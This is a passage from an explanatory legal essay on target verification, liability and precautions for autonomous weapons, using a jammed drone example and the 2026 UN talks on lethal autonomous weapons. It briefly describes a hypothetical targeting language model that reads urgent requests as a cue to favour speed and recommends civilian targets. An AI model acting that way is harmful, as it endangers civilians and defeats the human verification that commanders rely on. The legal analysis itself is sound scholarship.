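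"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A commander with a day to plan therefore has to do more than a crew with one minute to decide. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the duty to verify targets is customary law, so it also applies to states outside the Protocol.

A proof that the drone stops before it reaches a hospital matters most for the choice of weapon. It does not show whether the vehicle on the drone's camera is an army truck. It could also affect the estimate of civilian harm, because a commander may reasonably expect less harm from a drone that provably stays away from the hospital, if the assumptions hold.

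Attackers do not have to cancel an attack just because an assumption has failed. If jamming makes the drone's position estimate unreliable over empty fields, the expected harm to civilians may still be close to zero. Near a crowded hospital, the same error could make the expected harm excessive, and the attackers would then have to stop the attack if they could.

### When does the duty to verify end?

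A soldier who attacks a chosen target can verify it before firing. An autonomous weapon may instead receive a description, such as "mobile rocket launchers", and search for something that matches. Sari points out that rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but this does not establish that an object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits attacking that kind of object, and identifying the particular object. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", so Sari argues that the duty continues until somebody or something has identified the actual target. On this reading, people cannot complete verification before launching a weapon that will find its own target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)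 disagrees, holding that the operator must complete verification before launch.

The disagreement affects what attackers may do with a weapon they cannot contact. On the ICRC's view, commanders who cannot verify the targets in advance should not launch the weapon, or should restrict it tightly enough to do so. On Sari's view, the weapon may perform part of the verification. Sari's view fits the treaty's wording better, but Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on attacks. A machine cannot be held responsible for its part in the verification, so the people who launched it would have to justify relying on it.

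A proof about the matching software could support that justification, since it bears on the reliability of the information. The support would be weak if the commander had no reason to think the proof's assumptions held over the target. Sari also notes that attackers must verify the target before they can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a delay in verification delays that weighing.

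### Judging a decision by what was known

Courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available when they decided to attack. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The devastation turned out to be militarily unnecessary, but the judges accepted that he had honestly thought it necessary, given the facts as they appeared to him.

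Modern tribunals also ask whether the belief was reasonable. Sari explains that the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. In *Strugar*, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence suggested enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence to support this and found none.

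By analogy, "the manufacturer proved it was safe" would be a poor defence if nobody had checked whether the proof covered that day's conditions. The proof would support that claim only under different conditions.

Information can be reasonably available even if the commander has not read it. A court should not blame a commander for a jammer that investigators discovered a month after the attack. But it could consider an instruction in the unit's own files not to fly the drone without satellite signals.

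### One drone and four commanders

Suppose a version of the braking drone calculates its distance to a hospital using a stored map and its own position instead of a camera. The proof depends on satellite fixes keeping the distance error within 5 metres. A commander sends the drone to attack an artillery piece near the hospital, and an enemy jammer blocks the satellite signals.

The drone then relies on its inertial unit, whose acceleration readings may be off by 0.01 m/s², as in the earlier example. If the last satellite fix was exact, the position error can reach about 15 metres after 55 seconds, which is enough for the drone, flying at up to 8 metres per second, to reach the hospital. In this case the drone reaches the hospital and its warhead explodes.

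The physical facts are the same in each version below. The answers are arguments by analogy with the general rules on precautions.

| What the commander knew | Value of the proof as evidence of care | Can it count against its holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the jamming and the assumption | None for this flight without further evidence | Yes, strongly |
| Should have known of the jamming | Little | Yes, if the assumption was in the commander's instructions |
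| Could not have known of the jamming | Considerable | Hardly |
| Knew of the jamming but was never told of the assumption | Some, if relying on the official summary was reasonable | Mainly against whoever failed to pass the assumption on |

The written assumption weakens the commander's defence most when the commander knows of the jamming. A prosecutor or claimant no longer has to argue that the danger was obvious, because the commander had a document that described it. If the unit also had a drone guided by fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, choosing that drone would probably have been a feasible precaution.

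Knowing about a jammer does not make every flight unlawful. If the jammer covers only the last 20 seconds of the route, the position error should reach no more than 2 metres. The drone stops short as long as the error is below 11 metres, which it would reach after about 47 seconds without a fix. A commander who made this calculation from sound intelligence would have good evidence of care, even though the original proof assumed no jamming.

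The commander who should have known is harder to judge, because much depends on how much time the commander had. Suppose the morning intelligence summary gave the jammer's location and the launch checklist required the commander to read it, which would have taken two minutes. A commander who had all morning probably failed to take a feasible precaution. A commander whose unit was under artillery fire is easier to excuse, but the army might then have to explain why its procedure relied on someone reading the summary in those conditions.

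In the version where the commander could not have known, the enemy drives a new jammer into the area after launch and cuts the radio link. The proof, together with recent evidence that its assumptions held, helps show that the commander chose a suitable weapon. It remains good evidence even though the drone hit the hospital, because the commander is judged by what a careful person could have expected.

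The risk of jamming is foreseeable, though, if jammers appear somewhere along the front every day, even when their locations are not. A careful planner might have programmed the drone to break off after 30 seconds without a satellite fix, when its position error could be no more than 4.5 metres. If such a limit was feasible and nobody set one, the proof would be weak evidence of care.

The commander who was never told about the assumption may have read a one-page summary stating that the drone "has been proved to stop before protected buildings". Commanders have to rely on specialists for technical matters, so relying on the summary could be reasonable. But anyone who knows that a drone uses satellite navigation and that the enemy is jamming it might be expected to ask how the jamming affects the drone.

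The closest precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American aircraft struck after officials mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information. The committee was not a court, and it considered only whether to open a criminal investigation. But similar reasoning could protect a commander who relied on a summary that omitted the failed assumption.

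Writing down fewer assumptions, or not reading them, would be a poor way for a manufacturer or commander to avoid blame. Courts can consider what a commander should have known, and missing paperwork may itself suggest a lack of care. Kwik notes that many commentators consider it a clear violation of the law of war to deploy an opaque system without trying to understand it. A short list of assumptions also helps a holder who has followed it, because it shows which checks they made.

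### Does an honest mistake excuse the state?

A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a soldier, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. It must pay compensation for violations where appropriate, though it may still deny that any occurred.

If the drone hit the hospital even though the state's forces did everything feasible to avoid it, they have not broken their duties to take feasible precautions. If they neglected a feasible check, the state is responsible even if everyone honestly believed the drone was safe.

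Lawyers disagree about whether the state also breaks the ban on attacking civilians when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Some say it does not, because the law requires attackers to decide with incomplete information, and it would make little sense to permit a decision and then condemn it over a fact nobody could have discovered. Armies would also get less credit for being careful if the law treated all mistakes alike.

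The opposing view is that a mistake may excuse the soldier but not the state. The state chose the weapon, gained the military advantage, and usually holds the only evidence of whether the mistake was reasonable. The people in the hospital did nothing to cause the mistake but would bear the harm if the state were excused.

The reasonable-mistake view fits the duties of precaution better, but the opposing argument is a strong reason to pay compensation. States sometimes pay while leaving the legal question open. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without admitting liability, and the court never ruled on the mistake.

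The jammed drone also differs from a classic mistake of fact, such as the Vincennes crew's false belief about their target. The drone's commander knew that the building was a hospital and never aimed at it, but was wrong about the weapon, believing that its distance error would stay below 5 metres. Claimants would therefore have a stronger case if they focused on the choice of weapon and the failure to set a time limit than if they alleged a deliberate attack on a hospital.

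A state has particular difficulty when one official knew the assumption and another knew about the jamming. Perhaps neither was careless, but the army had both facts. It is unsettled how far a court would combine what different officials knew. Still, a review office can normally pass warnings to a drone unit, so a court could treat a failure to pass them on as the state's own failure to take feasible precautions. The Patriot office's vague warning before the attack at Dhahran was a similar failure, although the victims were the army's own soldiers.

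Claimants may have trouble getting the documents, because states often classify weapon files. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice let a claimant rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the events happened. A claimant could argue by analogy that a court should draw inferences if a state refuses to disclose which assumptions its proof relied on.

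### When is a machine's error an accident?

Kwik defines a genuine accident as a failure that occurs despite all feasible precautions, or one that nobody could foresee despite due diligence. In one of Kwik's invented cases, a language model helps officers choose targets. It performs well in tests, but under pressure the officers write urgent requests, which the model treats as instructions to favour speed over accuracy. It then recommends civilian targets. Neither the officers nor the engineers knew it would respond to urgency this way.

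A military lawyer could argue that the law tolerates some accidents, and that calling an error "AI" does not make it more foreseeable.

A critic would answer that armies know learned systems fail in surprising ways, even if they cannot predict the next surprise. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong building on each flight. An army that flies it 10,000 times should expect about ten such errors, though nobody can say which flights will go wrong. The total is a predictable result of the decision to use the drone, even if each error looks like an accident.

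Article 57 is better suited to judging a single attack than the combined risk of many. A 1 in 1,000 risk may make little difference to whether the expected harm from one flight is excessive. The overall error rate should matter more when an army decides which drone to buy, where to use it, and whether to add a second sensor.

Kwik also cites Hathaway and Khan's criticism that armies too readily call civilian deaths accidents when a persistent flaw, such as outdated intelligence, caused them. The cause of an accident can become such a flaw if the army keeps using the weapon unchanged. Once a drone has hit a hospital under jamming and the report has had time to reach the next commander, that commander can no longer plausibly say that nobody could have known.

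Kwik presents continued data collection from operations as best practice rather than an established legal duty, though a broad reading of Article 57's "constant care" requirement might support such a duty.

### When is a commander criminally liable?

A criminal conviction requires more than a failure to take precautions. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them. The Statute's general rule is that a person must mean to cause a result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Even an unreasonable mistake of fact excludes liability if it removes the required knowledge or intent, although a wildly unreasonable explanation is harder to believe.

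Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, has a disputed place in this law. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its gravest crimes. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this interpretation in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted their own Statute's general rule more narrowly, to exclude recklessness.

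The commander who knew about the jamming knew that the drone might hit the hospital, but not that it would, because a 15-metre error is the worst case after 55 seconds. A court that accepts recklessness could convict if the risk was serious and the commander consciously disregarded it, but a court that requires near certainty probably could not.

The commander who merely failed to read the intelligence summary was negligent, which is not enough for the war crime under either approach, though military discipline or national laws on negligent killing might still apply. The commander who could not have known committed no crime, and the one who was never told about the assumption usually committed none either.

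An attack can therefore be a violation by the state without anyone having committed a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had moved the aircraft away from a suspected missile threat, and when they entered the coordinates of their intended target, their sensors pointed to an open field. They then chose the hospital because it resembled the description of the target. US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

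Kunduz is a useful analogy because the open field was a visible sign that the targeting equipment was not working as expected. Central Command emphasized intention, but the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully" would also require asking about recklessness.

Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to a drone because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a court could not establish intent in a machine.

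### What can happen to makers and reviewers?

Article 57 does not directly bind a manufacturer that only supplies a weapon. Victims would normally have to sue the manufacturer under national law, which varies and often protects military suppliers.

American law gives manufacturers a reason to disclose their assumptions. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A clear statement that the drone's proof assumes no jamming could serve as such a warning. A manufacturer that knew about the danger from jamming but did not disclose it could lose this defence.

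Courts may also dismiss claims by victims of attacks in war because the claims arose from combat. A federal appeals court did so in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), where relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner had sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes' air-defence system. A lawsuit over the hospital could fail for the same reason before a judge looked at the proof.

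A manufacturer may still owe the army money under its contract. If the contract promised a drone that works under jamming, a proof that excludes jamming does not show that the manufacturer delivered one. Employees could face criminal liability in extreme cases, such as knowingly helping a commander attack civilians. An engineer's honest error in an assumption would be very different from such conduct.

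A reviewer's mistake may put the state in breach of its duty to review weapons, especially if the reviewer ignored jamming that the army expected. The reviewer would seldom have the knowledge or intent needed for a war crime, but might be disciplined for approving a proof without reading its assumptions. If the reviewer prohibited flights under jamming but headquarters failed to tell the drone unit, the written restriction would be evidence in the reviewer's favor and against headquarters.

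### Keeping the assumptions true

Limits on a weapon's use can prevent some of these disputes. For the jammed drone, the simplest is a time limit. If it breaks off the attack after 30 seconds without a satellite fix, the inertial unit's error stays within the 5 metres that the proof allows. The drone must also have a safe way to break off, such as climbing and returning by an inertial route that avoids protected buildings.

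Limiting the length of the whole mission helps keep information about civilians up to date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the target area at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 22% in five minutes and 95% in an hour. Assuming that the area contains no civilian traffic may be reasonable for a short attack but not for a long patrol.

Planners can limit a weapon to an area that they have surveyed, with few civilians and no known jammers. A jammed weapon may stray outside that area, so planners can leave a wide strip between the area and the nearest hospital.

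Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack helps with legal assumptions that mathematics cannot prove. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and become a civilian object again before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is much less likely to change status in that time. The ICRC describes the risk as lower, but not absent. The limit also does not help if the network mistakes a tractor for a tank.

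According to Sari, armies have so far used automated weapons mainly in this way. The Phalanx naval gun, for example, fires at incoming missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Drones that hunt for vehicles near towns rely on much less secure assumptions.

### What the UN talks had agreed by December 2026

States discuss such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of operations, and the number of engagements. Limiting the number of engagements would matter if an assumption failed unnoticed, because a drone allowed to strike once can make only one mistaken strike before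 people check what happened.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair presented the report the following week and said it covers human judgement and control, responsibility, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A proof that assumes no jamming could meet only part of that requirement.

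The agreed description of these weapons depends on what a system can do. It excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack choose the specific target or group of targets. It would therefore cover a drone that searches for any artillery in an area, but not one that finishes an attack on an artillery piece chosen by its pilot. Article 57 applies to attacks with either drone.

The report does not create a treaty. Before its adoption, Türkiye stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control, according to another automatic UN transcript. Austria welcomed the consensus but complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute. The ICRC had already objected in August that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

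The Convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia opposed a negotiating mandate, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

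Shortly before the conference ended, delegates considered a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result non-committal. The conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

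The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, states will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.
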